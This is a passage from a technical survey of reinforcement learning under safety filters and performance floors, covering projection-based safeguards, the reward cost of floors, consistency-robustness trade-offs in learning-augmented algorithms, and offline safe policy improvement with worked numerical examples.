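LA-OACP, the method for replenishable budgets, projects the proposed amount onto a permitted set instead of switching. A small change in the proposal then often produces a small change in the action, and training can use this. Yang and colleagues train the network to maximise the average utility of the whole safeguarded agent over the training inputs. Write θ for the network's weights, x̃ for the proposed amount and x for the amount after projection. By the chain rule, the effect of the weights on utility in a given round is

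∂F/∂θ = ∂F/∂x · ∂x/∂x̃ · ∂x̃/∂θ.

The middle factor is the effect of the projection. A numerical solver finds x, so there is usually no formula to differentiate, but implicit differentiation works without one. It uses conditions that hold at the solution, for example that the agent is exactly on the edge of the permitted set. These conditions must still hold after a tiny change in the proposal, and this determines how far x moves.

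In the earlier energy example, the agent could spend between 3.2 and 5.33 units. If the network proposes 4.5, the projection doesn't change it, and the middle factor is 1. If the network proposes 8, the agent spends 5.33. It would spend the same amount after a proposal of 7.9, so the middle factor is 0 and the network learns nothing from its proposal in that round.

With two resources, the network still gets part of the training signal. Suppose that the agent may spend at most 10 units in total. The projection turns both (8, 6) and (9, 7) into (6, 4), but it turns (9, 6) into (6.5, 3.5). The network can therefore learn how to divide the 10 units, but not that it should propose less. If the best action is (4, 4), well inside the permitted set, a network that proposes (8, 6) gets no signal to lower its total.

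In the simulation of AI models on solar power, the trained agent averaged 93.1 percent of the optimum at ρ = 0.3 and 93.0 percent at ρ = 0.6. Its baseline averaged 91.3 percent and an unprotected network 93.4 percent. The safeguarded agent did well, but these figures don't isolate the effect of training through the projection.

### The safeguard as part of the environment

When the dynamics are unknown, the agent can't compute how an action will change later states, so it can't differentiate through a whole episode. ACRL, the learning method Yang and colleagues built around their ceiling on cost at every step, treats the safeguard as part of the environment. The learned policy proposes an action, the environment projects it onto the permitted set, and the agent receives the resulting reward and next state.

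The state then has to include the balance that determines how far the agent may deviate from the baseline. In the earlier example with three steps, an agent that deviates as much as possible at each step may deviate by 0.2, 0.25 and 0.5. If it copies the baseline twice, it may deviate by 1.5 at the last step. Suppose each unit of deviation earns a reward of 1 at the first two steps and 10 at the third. Deviating at every step earns 0.2 + 0.25 + 5 = 5.45, while saving the whole balance for the last step earns 15. Without the balance in its state, a policy cannot learn that deviating now reduces how far it can deviate later, when deviation earns more.

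ACRL computes values backwards from the last step. For a state s that includes the balance, with physical part x, and a proposal ã that the safeguard projects to a,

Q_h(s, ã) = r_h(x, a) + E[V_{h+1}(s′)],

V_h(s) = max over ã of Q_h(s, ã).

The agent knows how the balance will change but must learn how the physical state changes. After each episode, ACRL fits a model of the dynamics to the data and keeps every model that fits almost as well. It then plans the next episode using whichever of these models gives the highest expected reward. If this optimistic model is right, the agent earns a high reward; otherwise, the episode provides data that help rule the model out. Optimism can be dangerous when mistakes have serious consequences, but the safeguard's calculation doesn't use the learned model, so the ceiling holds from the first episode.

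Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the learning regret, which is the total expected reward that the agent loses over K episodes compared with the best policy under the same safeguard. If the transition model is linear in its unknown parameters, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learning regret grows no faster than

√(H³ · V² · K · log(1/δ)),

up to constants and logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode and V is an upper limit on the value of a state. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, and with 100 times as many episodes the bound on it falls to about a tenth. Longer episodes make learning slower. Doubling H multiplies the bound by 2.8, or by 5.7 if V doubles as well. The failure probability δ applies only to this reward bound, not to the cost ceiling. More learning also cannot recover any reward that the safeguard itself rules out.

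These values are much harder to compute than the bound implies. The safeguard can use observed costs to enlarge its balance, but that calculation depends on every earlier cost and deviation, so the state has to contain them all. By step 100, this history contains 198 numbers, and a complete table would need 10^198 entries even if each number had only ten possible levels. Yang and colleagues suggest compressing the history into a few features or using methods for partly observed systems. An operator could also use the basic balance without the enlargement. It can be updated from its last value and the latest deviation, so it adds only one number to the state, but the permitted set is sometimes smaller.

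LOMAR's network has less information about its safeguard. Li and colleagues list the agent's own reward and the share of films already matched among its inputs, but not the baseline's total or the surplus. The network therefore can't compute its margin exactly, which may be one reason matched training gained so little.

### How the two approaches learn

When a safeguard replaces the action a policy proposed, the reward can be credited to either the proposed action or the one taken. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) found that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, although a simple alternative fixes the problem. Policy-gradient methods need only a small correction. They can adjust the probability of the proposed action according to the value of the action taken.

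*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares differentiating through the safeguard with treating it as part of the environment. It proves that when the set of permitted actions is convex, both approaches have the same best achievable reward. For a class of algorithms that choose actions at random and estimate only state values, the training updates are also identical.

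The approaches differ for policies that always make the same proposal in the same state. Many proposals lead to the same projected action, as (8, 6) and (9, 7) do. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Differentiation gives exactly zero signal for changes to a proposal that leave the projected action the same. If the safeguard is part of the environment, a perfect value estimate would also be flat across such proposals, but an imperfect learned estimate may have some slope. In tests with these policies, differentiation did clearly worse on three of four simulated tasks, and some runs failed to converge. In theory, ACRL's planning avoids this problem because it picks a proposal with the highest value and can break ties arbitrarily.

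A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposal and the projected action. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 4 for proposing (8, 6) and 1 for proposing (7, 5), so training pushes the network's proposals towards the permitted set. For the differentiated version, Markgraf and colleagues also trained a separate estimate of future penalties, which can guide the policy into the interior of the set. With either this estimate or a simpler penalty, whichever worked better, differentiation matched or beat the penalised alternative on all four tasks, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Penalties made random policies slightly worse on a navigation task where the shortest route runs close to obstacles.

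### Training the filter along with the policy

In all of these methods, the designer derives the safeguard first and then trains the policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that if a fixed filter blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged, the best policy trained through it earns as much reward as the best policy under the hard safety constraint. But the safeguards for floors change some safe actions too. For example, if a more valuable item could follow, LOMAR blocks even a match that would have turned out well. Training can find the best policy that LOMAR permits, but a policy that LOMAR doesn't permit might also meet the floor and earn more.

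Several recent methods learn the filter too, mostly for robots that must stay out of unsafe states. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train one network to predict the worst harm that will follow an action and a second to correct the proposed action. The second network's training loss is

(size of the correction)² + λ · max(0, predicted harm + safety margin).

The task policy trains through this filter on the ordinary task reward. On a simulated car task, it earned a return of 19.20, and all of its episodes were safe. When Zhang and colleagues trained the task policy without the filter in its environment, the return fell to 8.96 and the share of safe episodes fell to 98.4 percent. The effect is far larger than in LOMAR's film experiment, probably because LOMAR replaces a blocked choice with the greedy one, which usually earns a good reward, while FAITH's filter ignores the reward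 and searches for a safe action close to the proposed one.

A further test suggests that the policy needs to train through the filter, but that the two need not learn at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues froze the finished filter and trained a new policy through it, the return was 18.46, with no violations. On a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk without entering protected areas, FAITH kept 99.95 percent of episodes safe and retained 97 percent of the unfiltered return. Zhang and colleagues state that the learned filter has no formal guarantee, so these measured rates are not floors.

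In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) alternate between training a safety filter and training the task policy. They first learn a model of the dynamics from existing data, then train the filter inside it to avoid both failures and regions where the model is uncertain. Next, they train the task policy with the filter in place and use the new data to improve the model. As the uncertain region shrinks, the filter can permit more actions. A policy trained for the old filter would then be too cautious, so they retrain both the filter and the task policy from scratch in each round. When the task was to move a cart with a balanced pole to a target, the method had at most one failure per training run, at least 100 times fewer than the alternatives. It also had at least 100 times fewer failures on a simulated walking robot, but the region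 where the model was reliable grew slowly and the return stopped improving.

The filter and the policy can also be tuned together without giving up a guarantee. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), many simulated runs initially got stuck at the edge of an obstacle, where the robot was safe but could not reach its target. Joint tuning prevented this in the runs shown and kept the system in its safe set throughout. The proof requires a known model in which the control input enters linearly.

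Penalties for overrides are not always necessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains two competing robots, each through its own filter, without any reward term for overrides. The robots' policies choose actions at random during training, so they can still learn from rewards when the filter changes some of the actions they propose.

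## How much average reward does the floor cost?

In the two allocation experiments covered so far, a floor with no slack reduced the learned policy's average gain over its baseline by between about 14 percent (LA-OACP at ρ = 0.3) and 71 percent (LOMAR at ρ = 0.8). Better training could recover only part of this loss.

Write V* for the average reward of the best policy with no floor, V_floor for the best policy that meets the floor, V_safe for the best policy that the safeguard permits, and V for the policy that training actually produced. The total loss is

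V* − V = (V* − V_floor) + (V_floor − V_safe) + (V_safe − V).

Suppose these averages are 13, 12.5, 12 and 11.7. The floor itself then reduces average reward by 0.5, which nobody can recover without lowering the floor. The safeguard's conservatism reduces it by another 0.5, and the operator can shrink this loss with more accurate constants, such as a smaller W in LOMAR. The remaining 0.3 is due to imperfect training.

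### The reward that learning cannot recover

For ACRL, the learner that keeps its cost under a ceiling at every step, Yang and colleagues prove an upper bound on V* − V_safe:

V* − V_safe ≤ E[ Σ L_h · max(0, η − (λε + b + G_h) / Γ_h) ], summed over all steps h.

Here η is the largest distance, in any state, between the baseline's action and the best unrestricted policy's action. L_h is the most that a one-unit change in the action at step h can change the expected reward from then on. The safeguard adds λε + b to its balance at every step, G_h is any extra it gains from observed costs, and Γ_h is the weight it puts on a deviation.

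To derive the bound, consider a network that proposes the best unrestricted policy's action at every step. The safeguard permits any action within a radius of at least (λε + b + G_h) / Γ_h around the baseline's action. It therefore moves the proposal by at most η minus this radius, and not at all if the radius exceeds η. Each unit of movement reduces expected reward by at most L_h, and adding up these losses over all steps gives the bound. The bound also holds for the best policy under the safeguard, since that policy earns at least as much as the one considered here.

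Take the earlier example with three steps and weights of 2.5, 2 and 1. Let L_h be 10 throughout and ignore G_h. The bound is then:

| λε + b | η = 0.4 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |

The bound falls as the ceiling loosens and rises as the baseline acts less like the best unrestricted policy. If the minimum cost ε is zero, as it was for the fossil-power penalty, raising λ lowers the bound only through its effect on G_h.

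Yang and colleagues call this loss inevitable because the policies that stay within the ceiling are a subset of all policies. But the formula gives only an upper bound on the loss, and that bound includes loss caused by the safeguard being conservative. For example, with the earlier twofold overestimate of L_c, the bound in the top left cell rises from 3.5 to 7.25, although the ceiling is the same.

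Over many episodes, the unrecoverable loss outgrows the loss from learning. At 3.5 per episode, the bound on the unrecoverable loss rises from 350 after 100 episodes to 35,000 after 10,000, while the bound on the loss from learning grows only tenfold. A tight ceiling does speed up learning because it leaves fewer policies to explore. In the simulated data centre that postponed jobs, the agent with λ = 2 and b = 2 settled sooner, but after about 200 episodes, agents with looser ceilings were earning more reward.

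### What slack buys

For LA-OACP, the safeguard for replenishable budgets, Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on average utility. Write U* for the average of the best unrestricted learned policy and U_b for the baseline's. Let d be the average distance between the two policies' spending, added up over an episode, and θ the largest such distance on any input. If the network is the best possible one under the safeguard, then

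average utility ≥ max( U* − L(1 − γ)d, U_b ), with γ = min(1, s / (2ρLθ)).

The proof considers an agent that spends γ times the learned policy's amount plus (1 − γ) times the baseline's. This agent can get up to γLθ less utility than the baseline and end up with γθ fewer units of budget than the baseline. LA-OACP's condition multiplies both effects by ρ, so a slack of 2ρLγθ covers them. The agent's average utility is at most L(1 − γ)d below the learned policy's.

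Suppose that L = 1, ρ = 0.8, θ = 20, d = 10, U* = 100 and U_b = 94.

| Slack s | γ | U* − L(1 − γ)d | Guaranteed average | Floor when the baseline earns 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 94 | 75.2 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 92.5 | 94 | 67.2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 95 | 95 | 59.2 |
| 32 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 43.2 |

With no slack, the theorem guarantees only the baseline's average, whether ρ is 0.01 or 0.99. Without slack, γ is zero and the formula gives U* − Ld. Under the Lipschitz assumption, U* and U_b differ by at most Ld, so U* − Ld is never above U_b. In the example, the guaranteed average rises only when the slack exceeds 12.8.

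If utility has diminishing returns, the fixed blend described earlier gives a better guarantee without slack. When the blend puts weight ρ on the baseline's amount, its average is at least ρU_b + (1 − ρ)U*. In the example, this lower bound is 95.2, and the floor is still 75.2.

LA-OACP's bound also assumes the best possible network. If the actual network does worse by some amount on average, the bound drops by that amount. However bad the network is, the floor keeps average reward at or above ρU_b − s.

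### Average and worst results in the solar experiment

The experiments with AI models on solar power used s = 0, so the theorem did not guarantee any improvement on the baseline, OACP+. Yang and colleagues tested the policies on inputs like those in training and then on shifted inputs, made by adding noise to 30 percent of the test instances. In the table, "average" is a policy's average reward relative to that of an optimiser with full hindsight, and "worst" is the lowest share of the optimiser's reward that the policy earned on any test instance.

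| Policy | Average, familiar inputs | Worst, familiar inputs | Average, shifted inputs | Worst, shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 0.9340 | 0.8645 | 0.8975 | 0.7916 |
| Baseline (OACP+) | 0.9130 | 0.8565 | 0.9041 | 0.8411 |
| Guarded, ρ = 0.3 | 0.9311 | 0.8303 | 0.8953 | 0.7916 |
| Guarded, ρ = 0.6 | 0.9301 | 0.8223 | 0.8981 | 0.8003 |
| Greedy | 0.8574 | 0.8048 | 0.9000 | 0.8048 |

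On familiar inputs, the policy with a floor of ρ = 0.6 kept 81 percent of the learned policy's gain over the baseline. That is far more than the theorem guarantees, and the fixed blend would have guaranteed only 0.9214 on the same instances. On shifted inputs, the policy with the floor did slightly better than the learned policy alone, but worse than the baseline and even the greedy rule.

On familiar inputs, both guarded policies had a lower worst ratio than either the learned policy or the baseline alone. This is consistent with the floor, which at ρ = 0.6 guarantees a worst ratio of only 0.6 × 0.8565 = 0.51, below the measured 0.82.

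A guarded agent can earn less than either policy would alone because it follows a plan that neither would have chosen. Suppose it has 10 units of energy, worth 0.9 each in the morning, 0.5 at noon and 1 in the evening. The baseline spends everything in the morning and earns 9. The learned policy alone waits for the evening and earns 10. At ρ = 0.6, the safeguard makes the agent spend 6 units in the morning, which earn 5.4. If the learned policy then wrongly spends the other 4 at noon, the agent finishes with 7.4, which is less than either policy earns alone but still 2 above the floor of 5.4.

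A floor can raise the average reward of an imperfect network, though it can't raise V*. Yang and colleagues found that the guarded policy had a higher average reward than the learned policy alone at some values of ρ, and they attribute this to the baseline correcting bad predictions.

### Perfect advice and arbitrary advice

Research on learning-augmented algorithms measures the reward lost to protection differently. It treats the learned policy's output as advice and evaluates an algorithm both when the advice is perfect and when it is arbitrarily bad. Jin and Ma (2022), in *Online Bipartite Matching with Advice*, call an algorithm C-consistent if it always earns at least C times what following the advice exactly would have earned, and R-robust if it always earns at least R times the hindsight optimum, whatever the advice. Following perfect advice earns the optimum, so in that case C is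 also a share of the optimum. The frontier consists of the pairs (R, C) at which no algorithm can raise one number without lowering the other.

The earlier example of a recipient with one slot and no free disposal shows that such a trade-off exists. An item worth 1 arrives in the first of two stages, and the advice is to take it. The algorithm follows this advice with probability x.

- If an item worth W arrives in the second stage, the optimum is W and the algorithm earns at most x + (1 − x)W on average. For very large W, its share of the optimum approaches 1 − x, so R-robustness requires x ≤ 1 − R.
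- If nothing else arrives, following the advice earns 1 and the algorithm earns x. Its consistency is therefore at most 1 − R.

Jin and Ma show that an algorithm can reach C = 1 − R for any R up to one half. To get R = 1/2, it tosses a coin to decide which of the two stages to match and ignores the other. The optimum is at most the sum of the best matchings in the two stages, so the algorithm earns at least half of it on average. For a lower R, it does this with probability 2R and otherwise follows the advice. (The coin toss also explains why a positive R is possible here, although the first section found no positive competitive ratio without free disposal. With n stages, the same trick guarantees only 1/n.)

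The trade-off is much milder if an item's value depends only on who receives it, because no later item can then be worth more to a recipient than the one already there. With two stages, Jin and Ma prove that the frontier is

√(1 − R) + √(1 − C) = 1, for R between 0 and 3/4.

At R = 0.36, this gives C = 0.96, compared with 0.64 in the previous problem. The algorithm discounts each recipient's value as the recipient fills up. A range of discounts is compatible with the chosen R, and the algorithm uses the smallest for recipients that the advice recommends and the largest for the others.

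Many applications have more than two stages. Choo, Jin and Shin (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Fractional Matching*, studied items that arrive one at a time and can be split between recipients. They were the first to beat a coin toss between following and ignoring the advice at every level of robustness. Lindermayr, Megow and Paul (2026), in *Consistency–Robustness Tradeoffs for Online Bipartite Allocation with Multiple Stages*, improved on their result and gave a formula for k stages:

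C = k(1 − R)^(1/k) + R − (k − 1).

As k grows, this approaches 1 + R + ln(1 − R), which they prove for items that arrive one at a time. The table compares the results at R = 0.36 when an item's value depends only on who receives it.

| Arrivals | Method | C at R = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Jin and Ma | 0.960, the best possible |
| Three stages | Lindermayr and colleagues | 0.945 |
| One item at a time | Lindermayr and colleagues | 0.914 |
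| One item at a time | Choo and colleagues | 0.877 |
| One item at a time | Coin toss | 0.790 |

The two-stage limit of 0.96 also applies to longer sequences, so the best value for items that arrive one at a time lies between 0.914 and 0.96. If values depend on both the item and the recipient, nobody knows whether three or more stages allow anything better than a coin toss.

### How steep the trade-off is elsewhere

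The standard example for costs is ski rental. A skier can rent for 1 a day or buy skis for B, without knowing how long the season will last. Zhao and colleagues describe a rule with a setting λ between 0 and 1. If the predicted season is at least B days, the skier buys on day λB, and otherwise on day B/λ. The skier pays at most 1 + λ times the optimum if the prediction is right and at most 1 + 1/λ times if it is wrong. As B grows, no deterministic rule can improve on this trade-off.

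With B = 100 and λ = 1/2, a skier who expects a long season buys on day 50 and pays 149 in total. The optimum is 100 if the prediction is right but only 50 if the season ends on day 50, in which case the skier pays almost three times the optimum. At λ = 0.1, the skier pays at most 1.1 times the optimum if the prediction is right and at most 11 times if it is wrong.

These limits cover the worst prediction, and a skier can sometimes do better with the prediction actually received. For example, a skier who expects a short season could buy on day 100 instead of day 200. This costs nothing extra if the prediction is right, and if it is wrong, the skier pays at most twice the optimum instead of three times. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) shows that several rules on the classic frontier can be improved this way, and designs rules that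 are optimal for each prediction.

Results from 2026 show how much the trade-off depends on the problem. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) extends the ski-rental limits to choosing nodes in a growing network so that every link touches a chosen node. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) shows, with an argument like the single-slot one, that an energy buyer who relies more on advice must commit earlier, and so loses more if prices then fall. By contrast, *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (2026) finds almost no trade-off in deciding which pages to keep in a computer's cache. Its algorithm is optimal with perfect predictions, and its robustness is within a constant of the best possible.

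Giving up a little robustness can bring a large gain. *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent who makes increasing bids until one reaches an unknown threshold, and pays for every bid. Without predictions, an agent using the best randomised method pays at most 2.718 times the threshold on average. If the agent accepts a limit of 2.885 instead, a perfect prediction lowers the average payment to 1.443 times the threshold. The researchers prove that no method with that limit can do better.

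### Why a frontier is not the price of a floor

A robustness of 0.6 differs from a floor of ρ = 0.6 because robustness is measured against the hindsight optimum and the floor against the baseline. Many frontier results also hold only on average over the algorithm's random choices, whereas LOMAR and LA-OACP keep every episode above the floor.

The average reward lost to a floor therefore depends on the baseline, as the example with one slot shows. If the baseline takes the first item, the agent can follow the advice and take it too, even at ρ = 1. If the baseline waits and s = 0, any positive ρ forces the agent to wait too, because the next item could be worth any amount. If no second item arrives, the agent earns nothing, whereas following the advice would have earned 1. A floor that had to hold only on average would let the agent take the first item with probability 1 − ρ.

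Consistency also doesn't measure average reward, because it describes the worst input when the advice is perfect. The networks in LOMAR and LA-OACP maximise an average, and their advice is never perfect on every input. Yang and colleagues leave the best trade-off between average utility and a floor as an open problem.

### Advice that includes action values

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a Q-value for each action as well as recommending one. The Q-value is the total future cost or reward expected after taking that action. In *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) ask whether using these values improves the trade-off between average reward and the worst-case floor. Their method, PROP, combines the learned policy's action with that of a robust baseline in a system that changes over time.

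ROB is the baseline's worst ratio of expected cost to the lowest possible expected cost, and D is the size of the action space. If PROP receives only recommended actions, the operator must choose a fixed λ between 0 and 1. PROP's ratio is then at most 1 plus a term of order (1 − λ)D with good advice, and at most ROB plus a term of order λD with bad advice. Raising λ reduces the first added term and increases the second, and Li and colleagues prove that PROP can't make both much smaller.

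With Q-values, the ratio approaches 1 if the values are near-optimal and otherwise stays within ROB plus a term that vanishes as the episode gets longer. The agent can adjust how much it relies on the learned policy during the episode because a Q-value, unlike a recommended action alone, contains a forecast that the agent can check. Suppose the learned policy's Q-value predicts a remaining cost of 20 and the next step has a cost of 3. The new forecast should be about 17. If it is closer to 25, and errors like this recur, the agent has reason to rely more on the baseline.

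So Q-values do improve the trade-off, but for a weaker guarantee. PROP limits a ratio of expected costs, so a single episode can still go badly. Li and colleagues also assume that costs are Lipschitz and that the baseline damps disturbances, much as ACRL's safeguard does. If the floor must hold in every episode, a learned value can't justify a larger set of permitted actions, because it may be wrong on an input where the error would break the floor. The agent could still use learned values to choose among the permitted actions, taking the one with the highest estimated value instead of the one nearest to the proposal.

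### Choosing ρ and s

An operator should first decide how much loss is acceptable in a single episode, because average reward alone may not justify a floor. In the solar experiment, using the learned policy by itself gives the highest average reward if fewer than about 76 percent of future instances resemble the shifted test set. Above that share, using the baseline by itself gives the highest average. The guarded policy at ρ = 0.6 is never the best of the three on average, so the reason to use it is that it limits the loss in any one episode.

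The choice between a lower ρ and a higher s depends on when losses would do the most harm. If the baseline earns 3,000 in a typical episode, ρ = 0.99 with no slack and ρ = 1 with a slack of 30 both give a final floor of 2,970. Early in the episode, when the baseline has earned 100, the floors are 99 and 70, so slack gives the learned policy more room when room is most useful. But in an episode where the baseline earns only 30, the slack of 30 allows the policy to earn nothing, while ρ = 0.99 requires at least 29.7.

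Once the operator knows which floors are acceptable, they can use simulation to estimate how much each one reduces average reward. In allocation problems, the operator can replay recorded inputs, train a network for each candidate pair of ρ and s, and compare the networks' average rewards on inputs held back from training. The comparison should also include deliberately shifted inputs. If every acceptable floor reduces average reward too much, tightening the safeguard's constants is worth trying before lowering the floor.

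The extreme settings of R are rarely the best. Jin and Ma tested their algorithm on ride-sharing data from Chicago, with 50 riders in each of two stages and 100 drivers. Setting R to 0.15 instead of 0 reduced performance very little when the advice was perfect and improved it noticeably when the advice was poor. This suggests that even an operator who trusts the learned policy should keep some protection, although Jin and Ma measured R against the optimum and leave open how to choose it from data.

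The operator has to fix both numbers before an episode starts. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about trust settings in general, since nobody knows the size of the prediction error in advance. Lowering ρ mid-episode because the learned policy is doing well would break the original guarantee. The operator can change ρ freely between episodes, and each episode keeps the floor set at its start.

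## How can a policy learned from recorded data be guaranteed against its baseline?

A policy learned from recorded data can come with a guarantee that, with high probability, its average reward is no more than a set amount below the baseline's. Researchers call this safe policy improvement. It suits operators who have records of how the baseline performed but can't let an untested policy learn on the real system. A hospital, for example, may have years of treatment records but no acceptable way to experiment on patients.

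Write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The requirement is

P( J(new policy) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The tolerance ζ is a slack on the average, and the retained share is 1. The failure probability δ covers the risk that the recordings are misleading. At δ = 0.05, a method given many independent sets of recordings would return a policy that breaks the limit for at most about one set in 20.

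The inequality compares averages over episodes, so a policy can satisfy it and still do badly in a single episode. The learned policy in the first section's example does badly in one episode out of 100, but it meets the requirement even with ζ = 0 because its average is above the baseline's. More data would only strengthen the evidence that it meets the requirement, and the policy would still do badly just as often.

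### Testing a policy before release

The most direct approach is to estimate what a candidate policy would earn and release it only if the estimate is high enough. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, do this without ever running the candidate. The recordings contain the baseline's actions, so they correct for the difference by importance weighting. They multiply the total reward of each recorded episode by a weight

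w = product over all steps of (candidate's probability of the recorded action) / (baseline's probability of it).

Suppose episodes last one step, the baseline picks A or B with equal probability, and A earns 1 and B earns 0. A candidate that picks A with probability 0.8 would earn 0.8 on average. Recorded episodes with A get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and those with B get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Each action occurs in about half of the recordings, so the weighted average is close to 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0.8, the candidate's true average.

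The estimate is correct on average but can vary enormously when episodes are long. Twenty steps with a ratio of 1.6 each multiply to a weight of about 12,000, so one recorded episode can outweigh thousands of others. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) cites a proof that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with episode length.

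Thomas and colleagues therefore use a lower confidence bound instead of the estimate itself. They scale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1, cap each weighted reward at a number c, and compute

mean − √(2 · variance · ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where n is the number of test episodes. Capping can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid. If the mean is 0.7, the standard deviation 0.5, c = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.64 with 1,000 episodes and 0.39 with 100. An operator whose baseline earns 0.6 would release the candidate in the first case and keep the baseline in the second.

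The candidate must be tested on different episodes from those used to find it. If an operator tests two bad policies on the same data, each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10 percent, and a search over thousands of policies would almost certainly find a lucky one. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the recordings to choose one candidate, favouring policies they predict will pass, and the other four fifths to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in use.

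They also tried two less cautious bounds. A t-test assumes that the average of the weighted rewards follows a normal distribution, and a bootstrap estimates its distribution by resampling the data. In the example with 100 episodes, the t-test gives a bound of about 0.62, which is high enough for the candidate to pass. But with either method, the actual error rate can exceed the stated one, so the guarantee is only approximate.

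In Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill, the procedure with the cautious bound never approved a change after 50 recorded episodes, but it did approve improvements after 900. When cross-validation was used to limit how far the candidate could move from the baseline, 400 episodes were enough. In a version that repeats the procedure as new data arrive, fewer than 0.6 percent of approvals were wrong, although δ allowed 5 percent. There were no wrong approvals in a small grid world or in a simulation of online advertising built from a large company's data.

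The test compares the candidate with a number that the operator chooses. In these experiments, that number was an estimate of the baseline's average. If the estimate is 0.60 and the true average is 0.62, a policy that earns 0.605 can pass even though it is worse than the baseline. The proof also assumes that the environment doesn't change after the recordings.

Importance weighting works for any score that can be computed from a recorded episode. An operator who worries about bad episodes could score each episode 1 if its reward is at least 8 and 0 otherwise. The test would then give a lower bound on the probability that an episode meets this absolute floor. A floor relative to the baseline is harder to test this way, because the recordings don't contain both policies' rewards on the same input.

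*SNPL* (2025) uses the same data to choose a policy and to test it, rather than splitting the data between the two steps. It requires each of many candidates to meet targets on several measures, such as revenue and complaints. It computes lower bounds for every candidate, adds random noise to the bounds and to the pass mark, and keeps the candidates that pass. The noise limits how much this selection can depend on chance patterns in the data, so the method can correct the bounds for the reuse. Among the candidates whose corrected bounds all pass, it returns the one with the highest estimated value on the main goal. If there are none, it returns the baseline.

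### Comparing both policies in the same model

A test before release accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, even if the policy improves on the baseline in well-recorded states and is doubtful only in a few others. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, instead look for a policy that combines the two. They estimate a model of the environment from the recordings and consider the set U of all models that are compatible with the data. A model belongs to U if, for every state and action, its probabilities for the next state differ from the estimated ones by at most

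e = √( (2/N) · log(|S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ) )

in total. N is the number of times the action occurs in that state in the recordings, |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model is in U.

With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, an action that occurs 100 times in a state has an e of 0.71. The largest possible difference between two sets of probabilities is 2, so the data do not restrict the probabilities at all for an action that occurs 12 times or fewer.

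Requiring a new policy's worst reward over all models in U to exceed the baseline's best is a cautious but poor test for approving the policy. The following example from Petrik and colleagues shows why.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | 11 | −9 | −9 | 11 |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The new policy is better by 1 in both models, so it is certainly an improvement. But the test rejects it because its worst result, −9, is below the baseline's best, 10. The baseline would even fail the test against itself. The test compares the new policy in one model with the baseline in another, although only one model can be true.

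Petrik and colleagues subtract the baseline's reward within each model before taking the minimum:

max over π, min over m in U, of J(π; m) − J(baseline; m).

Here the result is 1, and the method selects the new policy. Unlike ordinary robust training, the method subtracts the baseline's performance from each policy's, so the baseline always scores 0 and the best policy scores at least 0. If the true model is in U, the new policy is no worse than the baseline on average, and ζ is zero.

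The best solution may have to choose actions at random. Suppose action A gains 1 over the baseline in model 1 and nothing in model 2, and action B does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them by a coin toss gains 0.5 on average in either model.

Finding this solution is NP-hard in general. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm assumes that the estimates are exact for every action the baseline takes, which makes the baseline's reward the same in all models and the problem easy to solve. This assumption is reasonable if the baseline always takes the same action in a state and the recordings contain many examples of it. However, Laroche and colleagues point out that some baselines take every action with some probability, in which case the algorithm assumes that all the estimates are exact.

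The algorithm did well in simulations, including one of a battery that buys and sells power. The physics of the battery is known, so data were needed only to estimate how the price moves between 10 levels, rather than the effects of 1,000 combinations of state and action. The algorithm improved on the baseline more than the alternatives did in most cases, although the results average only five runs. In another simulation, of customers using a website, a policy computed as if the estimated model were correct could be much worse than the baseline when data were scarce.

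### An adversarially trained model

*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea with neural networks. Its method, ARMOR, considers every model in a given class that fits the recordings almost as well as the best one. The theoretical version solves the same max-min problem as above over these models. The practical version alternates between changing the model to increase the baseline's lead over the learned policy, with a penalty for fitting the data badly, and changing the policy to reduce that lead.

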